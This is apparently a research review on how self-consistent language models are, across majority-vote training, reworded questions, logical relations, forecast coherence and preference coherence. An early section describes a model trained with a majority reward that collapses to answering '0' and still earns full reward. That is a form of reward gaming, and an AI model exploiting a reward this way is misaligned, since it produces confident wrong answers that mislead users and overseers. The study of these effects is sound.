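Rewarding the majority answer often improves accuracy, because that answer is often right. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) report an average gain of 20.4 percentage points over the untrained model, across seven models and five benchmarks. But the reward doesn't depend on correctness. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a proof that it drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1 even when that answer is wrong. If a model starts with a probability of 0.4 for a wrong answer and 0.35 for the right one, training will tend to make it give the wrong answer every time.

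This also happens in practice. *From the Inside Out* (2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. The share of attempts that gave the most common answer rose much faster under a majority reward than under training on correct answers, but accuracy did not improve to match. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a smaller Qwen model learned to answer 0 to unrelated science problems, much like the imaginary model that replies "7" to every question. On one problem, its working reached the correct answer of 68.4 grams of sucrose, but its final answer was 0. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

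Small technical choices can decide whether a model collapses like this. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) examines a bonus for rare answers in GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to others in its group. GRPO rescales rewards by division, and a fixed bonus prevents collapse if developers add it before this step but not after. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers still disagree about when training without correct answers works. Even if a company disclosed that it used a majority reward, outsiders could not infer how much agreement the reward had produced.

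### What developers disclose

The existence of these methods doesn't show that OpenAI trained its 2023 models for agreement. Most appeared too late, since consistency training against biases dates from 2024 and the majority reward in *TTRL* from 2025. But *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) traces the idea to Huang and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that fine-tuning models on their own majority answers improved them. OpenAI could have used something similar, or an unpublished method. However, training on majority answers rewards agreement only among answers to the same question, so it would not directly teach a model to match a next number with a rule. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about these models to establish whether it trained them for agreement.

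Olmo 3 offers a better test, because its developers released the training data and the model from every stage. Karouzos and colleagues describe the model as learning first to copy example answers, then to prefer the better of two answers to the same prompt, and then to earn rewards that a program can check. None of these stages scores answers to two different prompts together. Anyone could run the number-sequence test on each version to see at which stage the agreement appears.

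High scores from the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 would still leave some doubt, because those versions learned from answers written by other companies' models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4. If those companies trained their models for consistency, Olmo 3 could have learned it by imitating them. RL-Zero skipped that stage, so a high score from RL-Zero or the base model would be much stronger evidence that self-consistency can emerge without being trained for.

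## Reworded and ambiguous questions

Base models offer the clearest test of whether consistency can arise without training for it. In an early study of reworded questions, *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested three families of base models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which had learned only to fill in missing words in text. They point out that nothing in this training targets consistency.

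The ParaRel test set has 328 sentence templates for 38 relations, such as the one between a television series and the network that first showed it. "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" should get the same answer. The consistency score is the share of pairs of wordings of the same fact that get matching answers. If three wordings produce NBC, NBC and ABC, one of the three pairs matches, so the score is 33 percent. The models had to choose from a list of possible answers for each relation, which made agreement easier.

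| Model | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Consistency on facts the model never got right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 58.5 | 46.5 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 48.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0 | 52.1 | 43.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 46.8 |
| ALBERT-base | 29.8 | 49.8 | 41.4 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7 | 52.1 | 40.5 |
| Always the most common answer | 23.1 | 100 | 100 |

In each family the larger model was more consistent, by two to four points, but it was also more accurate. The last column covers only facts for which no wording produced the right answer, so accuracy cannot explain agreement there. On those facts, the larger BERT and RoBERTa models were more consistent than the smaller ones by less than three points, and the larger ALBERT was less consistent by one. Size added little consistency beyond what came with accuracy, although the comparison is rough because each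 model has its own set of facts it never got right.

More training text did not reliably help either. A small RoBERTa model trained on one million tokens was 37 percent consistent, while larger ones trained on 10 and 100 million tokens were 30 and 32 percent consistent, though they were more accurate. Consistency rose clearly only at a billion tokens, reaching 51 percent.

Elazar and colleagues then trained BERT-base to give similar probabilities to its answers across different wordings of the same question. After training on three relations, its consistency on 25 others rose from 58 to 64 percent. Without the accompanying training on text prediction, consistency reached 81 percent but accuracy fell from 46 to 17 percent, much like the collapse that rewarding majority answers can cause.

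### Rewording the question itself

Current models answer in free text and are far more accurate. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them, including GPT-4.1 and six sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen3 family. The questions came from SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K and the harder mathematics set MATH-500.

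GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, and the researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for the same thing as the original, and a separate model checked that the two implied each other. These filters left about eight paraphrases per question on GSM8K. The tested models answered with deterministic decoding, to rule out differences from random sampling.

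Each answer received a label. On the factual datasets the labels were "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", and on the mathematics datasets they were "correct" and "incorrect". Two measures matter most here:

- The mismatch rate is the share of questions where the label for the original wording differs from the most common label across the wordings.
- The conflict rate is the share of questions where the wordings produce at least two different labels.

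Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by 0 to 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. Results on individual questions were much less stable. When the models answered without long written reasoning, the mismatch rate reached 23 percent and the conflict rate 47 percent, both for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model. GPT-4.1 had a mismatch rate of 3 percent on GSM8K and 14 percent on SimpleQA.

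Average accuracy can hide many changed answers because changes in opposite directions cancel. Qwen3-1.7B got 65 of 385 TruthfulQA questions right in the original wording, and its majority answer was also right on 65. But the published rates imply that 22 right answers were lost and 22 others gained. Those 44 changes make up about half of the 89 mismatches (23 percent of the questions). The other 45 must have been switches between a wrong answer and no attempt.

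The paraphrases are a possible source of error. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 92 to 98 percent of about 1,250 pairs, with the lowest figure on GSM8K. If 7.6 percent of GSM8K paraphrases changed the question's meaning, and these errors were spread at random, nearly half of all sets of eight would contain at least one. Such errors strongly affect the conflict rate but have much less effect on the mismatch rate, which uses a majority vote.

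Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with paraphrases that GPT-5 had also approved. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1 to 2.0 percent and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7 to 1.4, but Qwen3-0.6B's rose from 17.7 to 18.8, widening the gap between the strongest models and the weakest. Faulty paraphrases therefore probably caused a good part of the strongest models' apparent inconsistency, while the weakest model's was real.

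The paper also reports how often a model answers every wording correctly, but these figures are less reliable. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, one table gives 70.0 percent and another gives 87.2 percent.

### Model size and written reasoning

The Qwen3 models allow a comparison of sizes within one family. Each cell gives the mismatch rate in percent, first without and then with long written reasoning before the answer:

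| Parameters | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1 / 28.4 | 21.9 / 20.0 | 17.7 / 12.5 | 23.3 / 11.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 21.8 / 13.7 | 23.1 / 17.7 | 11.4 / 7.2 | 11.9 / 1.6 |
| 4 billion | 20.3 / 18.8 | 19.0 / 10.9 | 5.7 / 3.8 | 7.3 / 3.0 |
| 8 billion | 16.3 / 20.2 | 15.7 / 8.0 | 4.8 / 2.8 | 8.4 / 2.2 |
| 14 billion | 16.3 / 19.2 | 11.7 / 9.9 | 3.3 / 3.1 | 5.6 / 2.9 |
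| 32 billion | 15.0 / 20.5 | 13.7 / 9.5 | 4.1 / 3.1 | 6.2 / 2.1 |

The mismatch rate without reasoning, averaged over the four datasets, fell from 18 percent in the smallest model to about 10 percent in the largest. Most of that drop had occurred by 14 billion parameters. Reasoning lowered the rate at every size on TruthfulQA and both mathematics datasets. On SimpleQA it made the three largest models less stable, perhaps because reasoning helps little when a model has not learned the fact.

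Consistency therefore rose with capability on three of the four datasets. To see whether it rose beyond what accuracy implies, one can apply the same correction for chance that Mancoridis and Hitzig used, (C − p) / (1 − p). Here C is the share of questions without a mismatch, and p is the share expected if being right in the original wording had no connection with being right by majority vote:

p = a·m + (1 − a)(1 − m)

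where a is accuracy on the original wording and m is the accuracy of the majority answer. For Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K without reasoning, a is 0.627 and m is 0.603, so p is about 0.53. C is 0.82, which gives a corrected score of 0.63. From the smallest model to the largest, the scores are 0.63, 0.61, 0.66, 0.66, 0.72 and 0.67. (These are calculations from the published tables and do not appear in the paper.) The mismatch rate fell by more than three quarters, but most of that fall is what the rise in accuracy would produce anyway.

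The result is somewhat better for the paraphrases that GPT-5 also approved. If accuracy on the original questions stayed about the same, the corrected score rises from about 0.6 in the smallest model to about 0.75 in the largest, a modest rise in consistency beyond what accuracy accounts for.

Wrong answers provide another check on consistency, because two wrong answers to the same mathematics problem can be different numbers. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, answers GSM8K problems correctly 58.3 percent of the time. When it answers two randomly chosen wordings of the same problem, exactly one answer is right in 23 percent of pairs, so both are wrong in about 30 percent. The two answers differ in 42 percent of pairs, and subtracting the 23 percent with one right answer leaves 19 percent with two different wrong answers. When the model was wrong twice, it therefore repeated the same wrong number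 about 37 percent of the time (11 of 30). The same calculation gives about 70 percent for the largest model.

The published figures are rounded and the largest model made few errors, so its 70 percent could easily be 15 points too high or too low. Some of its "errors" may also be correct answers marked wrong because of mistakes in the answer key, and a good model would repeat those however the question was worded. Even so, this is the better evidence in the study that consistency grows for reasons other than accuracy, since neither answer in these pairs counts as correct.

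### When failure looks consistent

Qwen3-0.6B has the lowest mismatch rate of its series on SimpleQA without reasoning, at 9.1 percent, but it answered 0.0 percent of the questions correctly. If the researchers had recorded only "correct" and "incorrect", every answer would have had the same label and the model would have looked perfectly consistent. Naming a different wrong city for each wording would not have changed the score.

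The third label shows some of the instability. In the original wording, the model gave a wrong answer to 9.7 percent of the questions and declined to answer the rest. By majority vote, it gave a wrong answer to 1.6 percent. The two results differ on 9.1 percent of the questions, where one is a guess and the other is a refusal to answer. Different wrong guesses still get the same label, so three labels can't show all the disagreement.

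This also affects comparisons between models. Qwen2.5-7B (1.8 percent) and Llama-3.1-8B (2.6 percent) had the lowest mismatch rates on SimpleQA, but they declined to answer at least about 96 percent of the questions. GPT-4.1, by far the most accurate model, had a rate of 13.9 percent. Someone who ranked the models by this measure would conclude that capability makes them less consistent. The smallest Qwen3 model's low rate breaks the trend with size in the table above for the same reason.

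Looking only at questions that a model first answered correctly avoids this problem. When the majority answer replaced the original one, GPT-4.1 lost 11 percent of its correct SimpleQA answers, GPT-4.1-mini lost 17 percent, GPT-4o 32 percent and GPT-3.5 42 percent. By this measure, the most accurate model is also the most stable. But the measure is biased against weaker models, because more of their correct answers are lucky and so less likely to survive rewording.

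On the mathematics datasets, comparing the numerical answers solves the problem completely. When Qwen3-0.6B answered two random wordings of a GSM8K question, the correctness labels differed 23 percent of the time, but the answers differed 42 percent of the time. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 9 and 11 percent. Scoring by correctness alone missed almost half of the weakest model's inconsistency but little of the strongest's, so it understated how much consistency improved with size.

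### A neutral sentence before the question

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, left the question unchanged and put an irrelevant sentence before it. One example asks how many more people visited Buckingham Palace on one day than on the day before. The added sentence says that many tourists visited an ancient castle during the weekend. Keeping the original wording avoids the risk of changing the question's meaning through paraphrase, although the researchers still had to check that the added sentences didn't hint at the answer.

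They call their measure cross-contextual consistency, or C3:

C3 = 1 − D(P, P′)

P is the distribution of a model's answers to the plain question, P′ is the distribution of its answers when sentences are added to the question, and D is a distance between the two, scaled from 0 to 1. P and P′ are each estimated from 30 sampled answers per question. The main tests covered 16 models on six benchmarks.

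C3 predicted correctness better than asking the same question repeatedly and measuring agreement. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, C3 reached 0.92 and repetition 0.86. On SimpleQA the figures were 0.82 and 0.79. On high-school statistics questions C3 reached only 0.60, partly because the models often gave the same wrong answer in every context.

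Within the Llama and Mistral families, C3 generally predicted correctness better in larger models. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain level of capability before its answers are stable enough for the remaining instability to be informative. This concerns what consistency indicates and doesn't by itself show that larger models are more consistent. The closest evidence for that is a chart of 26 models on the statistics questions, in which C3 tends to be higher for newer models. Release date is only a rough stand-in for capability, and the chart covers one benchmark.

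C3 also differs from the cross-context consistency that Bartsch and colleagues measured, despite the similar name. C3 measures whether irrelevant context changes a model's behaviour, so a model can get a perfect score and still contradict itself. If a model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, with or without an added sentence, the two distributions are identical and C3 is 1, but two of its answers agree only half the time.

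### Names with several meanings

Rewording tests usually assume that a question has one meaning. But a name such as "apple" can refer to a fruit or a company, so a model has to choose a reading before it can answer. *To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on 49 such names. It checked separately whether a model knew the relevant facts and whether it applied them under the right reading.

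The models chose the correct reading 85 percent of the time on average, and as little as 75 percent when the prompt gave too few clues. They favoured certain readings and sometimes failed to use facts they had shown they could recall. This fits the idea that models have a stable default reading, which helps their answers agree on a sequence like 7, 11, 15 but causes errors when the user means something else. High consistency on ambiguous number sequences therefore need not carry over to ambiguous names, where a good answer depends on the context.

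### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Researchers disagree about whether models are very sensitive to wording. The best-known evidence that they are comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which changed only the formatting of prompts that contained worked examples. The accuracy of Meta's open model LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 points between formats. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the sensitivity. How well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another, so comparing models in a single format can be misleading.

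Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring causes much of this sensitivity to wording. Many benchmarks look for an answer in a fixed form or compare the probabilities of the answer options, so a correct answer in an unexpected form gets no credit. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and scored the answers in two ways, with these rules and with another language model as judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored between 25 and 90 percent under the rules, depending on the template. With the judge, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. The ranking of the four open models also varied much less, and its average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

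They found the same effect in an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2. This model is a smaller relative of the one that showed the 76-point gap. They did not rerun the original experiment, but rigid scoring could well account for much of that gap.

The objection applies much less to the 2026 results, because neither study depended on finding an answer in a fixed format. Faghih and colleagues used four language models as judges on the factual questions and accepted a label only if at least three agreed. On the mathematics questions, they treated equivalent forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. Wu and colleagues also used a language model to decide whether two answers were equivalent. Judges make mistakes, which can still create false disagreements.

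The two sides also measured different things. Hua and colleagues mainly show that average accuracy is stable, which Faghih and colleagues also found, but results on individual questions were less stable. For each of six datasets, Hua and colleagues had human annotators mark one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The answers were all correct or all incorrect on only 73 percent of the questions. The share was 86 percent on ARC-Challenge but 52 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hua and colleagues present these results as evidence of stability, but correctness varied between templates on the other 27 percent of questions, even without rigid scoring.

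Their templates also keep the wording of the question fixed. They change the instructions around it, the labels on the answer options or, for mathematics, the worked examples, much as Bartsch and colleagues changed the instructions around their sequences. Rewording the question is a different test, and a model could be stable on one and not the other.

Both teams tested GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA, which allows a rough comparison. Its correctness stayed the same under all 12 templates on 88 percent of the questions, and its label stayed the same under every paraphrase on 82 percent. Both figures can overstate the model's consistency, because it got only about 15 percent of SimpleQA right in the paraphrase study. Most of the agreement must be on questions it got wrong every time, and its wrong answers may have differed.

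### Whether training explains the stability

Hua and colleagues mention that widely used instruction-tuning collections, such as FLAN, deliberately present tasks in many different wordings. If the same kind of question has the same kind of correct response in every wording, learning those responses also teaches the model to ignore the wording, even without any reward for agreement. This makes it harder to say that stability under rewording emerges without being trained for. The Qwen3 and GPT models in these studies have all been post-trained, so their results can't show how much of their stability came from text prediction alone.

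Models may even tolerate changes that no reader would see. The same text can usually be divided into tokens in many ways, and a model is normally given only one of them. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) write that earlier researchers found instruction-tuned models still perform well in English when the text is divided differently, and suspected that post-training was the reason. Ghosh and Jyothi tested this in 27 languages and found much larger losses in some than in others. On average, accuracy fell by 24 percent of its usual value for Llama-3.1-8B, 11 percent for Qwen3-8B and 10 percent for Gemma-3-12B.

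Llama and Qwen had almost the same accuracy with the usual tokens, but Llama lost twice as much accuracy as Qwen when the same text was split into tokens differently. Capability alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. Fine-tuning on English text split in varied ways made the models more stable, both in English and in other languages.

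## Logical relations between statements

A consistent model should give the same answer to two wordings of one question, and its answers to different questions should fit together logically. For example, if it accepts that a golden retriever is a dog, it should also accept that it is a mammal and reject the claim that it is a reptile. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested twelve base models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3 and Qwen3 families on relations like these. Because these were base models, post-training cannot explain the results. The larger models scored lower on two of the five tests, a pattern called inverse scaling.

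### From the next word to an accepted statement

Richardson and colleagues removed the last word of each statement and looked at the probabilities of possible next words. After "A golden retriever is a", for example, they read off the probabilities of "dog" and "mammal".

A low probability does not mean that the word would be wrong. If fifty words fit equally well, each gets only 2 percent. To correct for this, the researchers multiply the odds of the word by the approximate number of plausible continuations:

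odds of acceptance = e^H · p / (1 − p)

Here p is the probability of the word, and H, the entropy of the most likely tokens (for instance, those that make up 95 percent of the probability), measures how widely the probability is spread among them. In the paper's example, a small model gives "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and 0.00003 after "A computer is an". With about 53 and 61 plausible continuations, the formula gives acceptance probabilities of 0.23 and 0.002. The paper prints 0.58 and 0.001, which do not follow from its formula, but the contrast is similar.

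The next step combines the statements. An implication fails only if the model accepts the premise and rejects the conclusion. If p₁ and p₂ are the acceptance probabilities of premise and conclusion, and the two are independent, the probability that the implication holds is

1 − p₁(1 − p₂)

Setting both to 0.5 gives 0.75, the chance baseline, and an example passes if it scores above that. The five tests are:

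| Test | Example | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Forward implication | If a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal | 0.75 |
| Transitivity | If a golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, it is a mammal | 0.875 |
| Negation | Accept "dog" after exactly one of "is a" and "is not a" | 0.5 |
| Mutual exclusivity | Accept exactly one of "mammal" and "reptile" | 0.5 |
| Spatial exclusivity | Accept exactly one of "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" | 0.5 |

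### Why the larger models scored lower

These are the percentages of examples that passed, for the smallest and largest model in each family:

| Model | Transitivity | Forward implication | Negation | Mutual exclusivity | Spatial exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 270 million | 81.0 | 79.7 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 18.5 |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 40.4 | 45.2 | 19.2 | 54.7 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3, 1 billion | 52.7 | 68.7 | 23.1 | 64.0 | 31.5 |
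| Llama-3, 8 billion | 35.2 | 50.0 | 22.7 | 60.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 76.4 | 82.8 | 17.2 | 58.2 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 56.4 | 64.1 | 20.9 | 65.9 | 12.6 |

Scores for transitivity and forward implication fell in every model family, and they also fell when the researchers estimated the number of plausible continuations in two other ways. Scores for spatial exclusivity depended so much on the estimation method that their trends mean little. For example, the largest Gemma model scored 24 percent with one method and 59 percent with another.

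An implication holds whenever its premise is false, so a model that lacks knowledge of the premise can still pass. An example passes if the model gives the premise a probability (p₁) below 0.25, regardless of the probability it gives the conclusion (p₂). It also passes whenever p₂ is higher than p₁. In Gemma-3, the share of examples where p₂ was higher than p₁ fell from 65 percent in the smallest model to 30 percent in the largest.

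One example asks the model to complete "Ctenocephalides felis is a type of", which is the scientific name of the cat flea:

| Model | Accepts "flea" | Accepts "insect" | Implication holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 270 million | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The small model passes because it does not recognise the flea, while the large model gives the more specific and informative answer and fails. Richardson and colleagues say their result shows only that larger models may distribute probability differently across related statements, not that they are worse reasoners overall.

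The problem is more serious than they suggest, because in forward implication the two words are alternatives for the same blank, so a higher probability for one leaves less for the other. Suppose a model can correctly identify fleas as insects, but gives "flea" a probability of 0.9 and "insect" 0.05 because "flea" is the better completion. There is then little more than one plausible continuation, so the correction changes little. The acceptance probabilities are about 0.92 and 0.06, and the implication scores 0.14. The low figure for "insect" reflects a choice between two true words. A fairer test would present each full statement separately and ask whether it is true.

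A further test required the model to accept all the true statements in an example, so that it got no credit for ignorance. Forward implication scores then no longer fell with model size in Gemma-3 (39.5 to 40.7 percent) and Qwen3 (51.6 to 53.3), but they still fell in Llama-3 (60.8 to 43.9). Competition between words still confounds this test. At best, the scores stay level as models grow, which does not support the idea that consistency emerges with capability.

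Mutual exclusivity rose with model size in Qwen3 and Gemma-3 but not in Llama-3. Models get some help on this test because any probability they give to "mammal" is no longer available for "reptile". A model that has learned the right category will also pass, so the rise may be due to better accuracy rather than self-consistency.

The study is also limited to single-token words in simple sentences, which a program generated from databases of facts, and to models with at most 14 billion parameters. Larger base models might behave differently.

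### Denying what one has just said

The negation results are harder to explain by competition between words, because "is a" and "is not a" are separate prompts. All twelve models passed only 16 to 23 percent of the examples, and scores barely changed with model size. A model can fail by accepting "dog" after both "A golden retriever is a" and "A golden retriever is not a", which is a contradiction, or after neither, perhaps because it expects an adjective such as "friendly" after "is a". The published scores don't distinguish between these two failures.

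*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that open and commercial models often repeat their original answer after the prompt is negated. They changed their answer in only 28.9 to 62.6 percent of cases, depending on the model, and were less likely to change an answer they had been confident about. When they did change their answer, the new one nearly always belonged to the right category.

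Measured consistency also depends on how researchers obtain the probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured how far the probabilities of a statement and its negation were from adding up to 1 in Qwen3.8-27B. With the same weights, the violation was 0.293 when the researchers read the probabilities from the first token of the answer, but 0.122 when the model stated them in words. The low scores of the base models are therefore not directly comparable with results from post-trained models that write down a probability.

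### Forecasts that should add up

Stated probabilities are what matters in forecasting, where nobody can check the answers yet but anyone can check whether they fit together. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two of the models in the number-sequence experiment, about events years in the future. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2:

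| Check | What consistency requires | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo (%) | Strong violations, GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 52.6 | 10.9 |
| Paraphrase | The same probability for every wording | 30.8 | 12.5 |
| Monotonicity | For example, the 100-metre world record never gets slower | 42.0 | 16.0 |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) · P(B) = P(B given A) · P(A) | 68.6 | 58.8 |

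GPT-4 was much more consistent than the other model on three checks. Fluri and colleagues treat Bayes' rule as the exception and suggest that complex checks may keep exposing failures in better models. But they score that check by the square root of the difference between the two sides of the rule, so a difference of only 0.04 counts as a strong violation. The check also used just 51 sets of questions, and the two models' counts of strong violations differed by five. These results don't establish whether GPT-4 was also more consistent on Bayes' rule.

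When Fluri and colleagues asked identical questions repeatedly, random variation in the answers accounted for less than 20 percent of the strong violations they had found with paraphrases.

They also tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by telling it to write out the opposite question first and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent and violations of Bayes' rule from 58.8 to 68.6 percent. With so few questions, the increases may be noise, but the results show no sign that making the model more consistent about negation made it more consistent in other ways.

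The same paper has a cleaner test of capability, although not on a language model. The chess engine Leela should give the same evaluation to positions that are equivalent under the rules, such as mirror images. When it searched eight times as many positions before answering, it had 3 to 6.6 times fewer inconsistencies. The network was the same, so differences in training can't explain the improvement.

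### Measuring a contradiction by what a gambler could win

The 2023 checks each used their own scale, so their results are hard to compare or add up. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) puts ten checks on one scale by treating forecasts as betting prices. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 percent chance of winning the same election, a gambler can bet against both and profit whoever wins. The measure of inconsistency is the largest profit the gambler can guarantee.

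For an event with probability p and its negation with probability q, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

If p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, their sum is off from 1 by 0.1 and V is about 0.01, the threshold the researchers chose for failing a check. If p is 0.89 and q is 0.01, the sum is also off by 0.1, but V is about 0.057. An error of a few points matters more near 0 or 1, where it can make a rare event seem impossible.

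Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used questions that had already been settled, so they could also compute the Brier score (here the squared error of each forecast, or 0.25 for always saying 50 percent). The correlations between inconsistency and the Brier score were mostly positive:

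| Measure of inconsistency | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Conditional probability: P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |

More consistent models were therefore usually better forecasters, though not by every consistency check. The models' error rate on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38. Inconsistency predicted forecasting errors slightly better than the MMLU error rate did, but the researchers acknowledge that the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting errors may arise partly because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting.

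OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, still failed the negation check on 58 percent of the market questions and the paraphrase check on 56 percent.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by asking it related questions and replacing its forecasts with the prices the gambler would have set. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

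Training a model to forecast had a wider effect. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports results on the same ten checks before and after Qwen3-8B was trained to forecast with reinforcement learning. Guaranteed profits fell by 15 percent overall, by 75 percent on the check for "A and B", and by 67 percent on the check that an event is never more probable than its consequences, but they rose on the negation check. Better forecasting can apparently bring some consistency, but not on every logical relation.

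### Models of 2026

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used a similar betting measure on 15 newer models. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that wins whatever happens.) Each model saw 60 days of a stock's returns and, in a separate conversation for each event, gave probabilities for 14 events on the next day, such as a return within a certain range. The score is the distance from the model's probabilities to the nearest consistent set, measured by the largest change to any single probability.

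The scores ranged from 0.2 percentage points for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.91.

Part of this agreement is arithmetic, because inconsistency by itself makes a model's forecasts less accurate. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to rain and 0.7 to no rain. Lowering both by 0.1 makes them consistent. It also reduces the sum of the two squared errors, from 0.74 to 0.72 if it rains and from 0.34 to 0.32 if it stays dry.

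General capability does not explain the ranking well. GPT-OSS-120B, from August 2025, was more consistent than the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model ran at its provider's default reasoning setting, so the ranking may partly reflect how long the models reasoned before answering.

Andrews and Sarkar varied the prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. When they asked about all 14 events at once, the inconsistency almost vanished, since the model could then fit its answers to one another. In separate conversations, even adding an irrelevant note to the prompt, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", significantly increased the inconsistency. Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95 percent of the answers were the same in all five runs.

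Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found a clearer advantage for some of the strongest models. A model might read the past record of a news source and estimate, in separate conversations, whether the source is careful and how likely its report is to be true in each case. If it says that the source is careful with a probability of 0.6, and that the report is true with a probability of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if not, its direct estimate for the report should be

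0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

On 90 such problems, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct estimates differed from its own calculated values by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9. The small Claude Haiku 5.5 was about three times as inconsistent as Opus on the logarithmic scale Potash used for the main comparison. Longer reasoning was not associated with better consistency.

Because every problem had an exact answer, Potash could also measure accuracy. Within each model, the less consistent answers tended to be less accurate. But accuracy did not fully explain consistency, since GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average inconsistency even though Gemini's errors were nearly twice as large. GLM's inconsistencies mostly changed direction when Potash reworded the question, so averaging across wordings would remove much of them, while Gemini's tended to persist.

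Potash says these models were not trained for this kind of consistency. Outsiders cannot verify that for the commercial models, and such training clearly works. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) started with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. Its probabilities for an event and its negation should have summed to 1, but the sum was typically off by about 22 percentage points (the square root of the published mean squared error). They then trained a smaller Qwen model to read the forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions and revise the forecasts together, rewarding it for both accuracy and consistency.

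Violations fell by 82 to 90 percent, depending on the type, and the Brier score improved by 9.3 percent. Moving the original forecasts to the nearest consistent values removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8 percent. Without the written reasoning, the trained model improved the score by only 2.7 percent. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore depended on reconsidering the evidence.

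## Preferences between outcomes

Unlike forecasts, which should also match what happens, preferences only need to be consistent with one another. There is no correct choice between a kayak and a horse, for example, so if a model's choices form a consistent order, accuracy alone cannot explain it.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report that models' preferences between outcomes become more consistent with scale, and argue that models acquire these preferences without developers explicitly programming them. This is the strongest later claim like the one Bartsch and colleagues made, and it covers many more models than theirs did.

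### From choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt showed a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and told it to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. The researchers presented each pair ten times in each order, at temperature 1, and counted how many of the 20 answers favoured each outcome. "Preference" here means only a tendency to choose one outcome over another.

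They call preferences coherent if they satisfy two conditions from decision theory:

- Completeness: for any two outcomes, the model prefers one of them or is indifferent.
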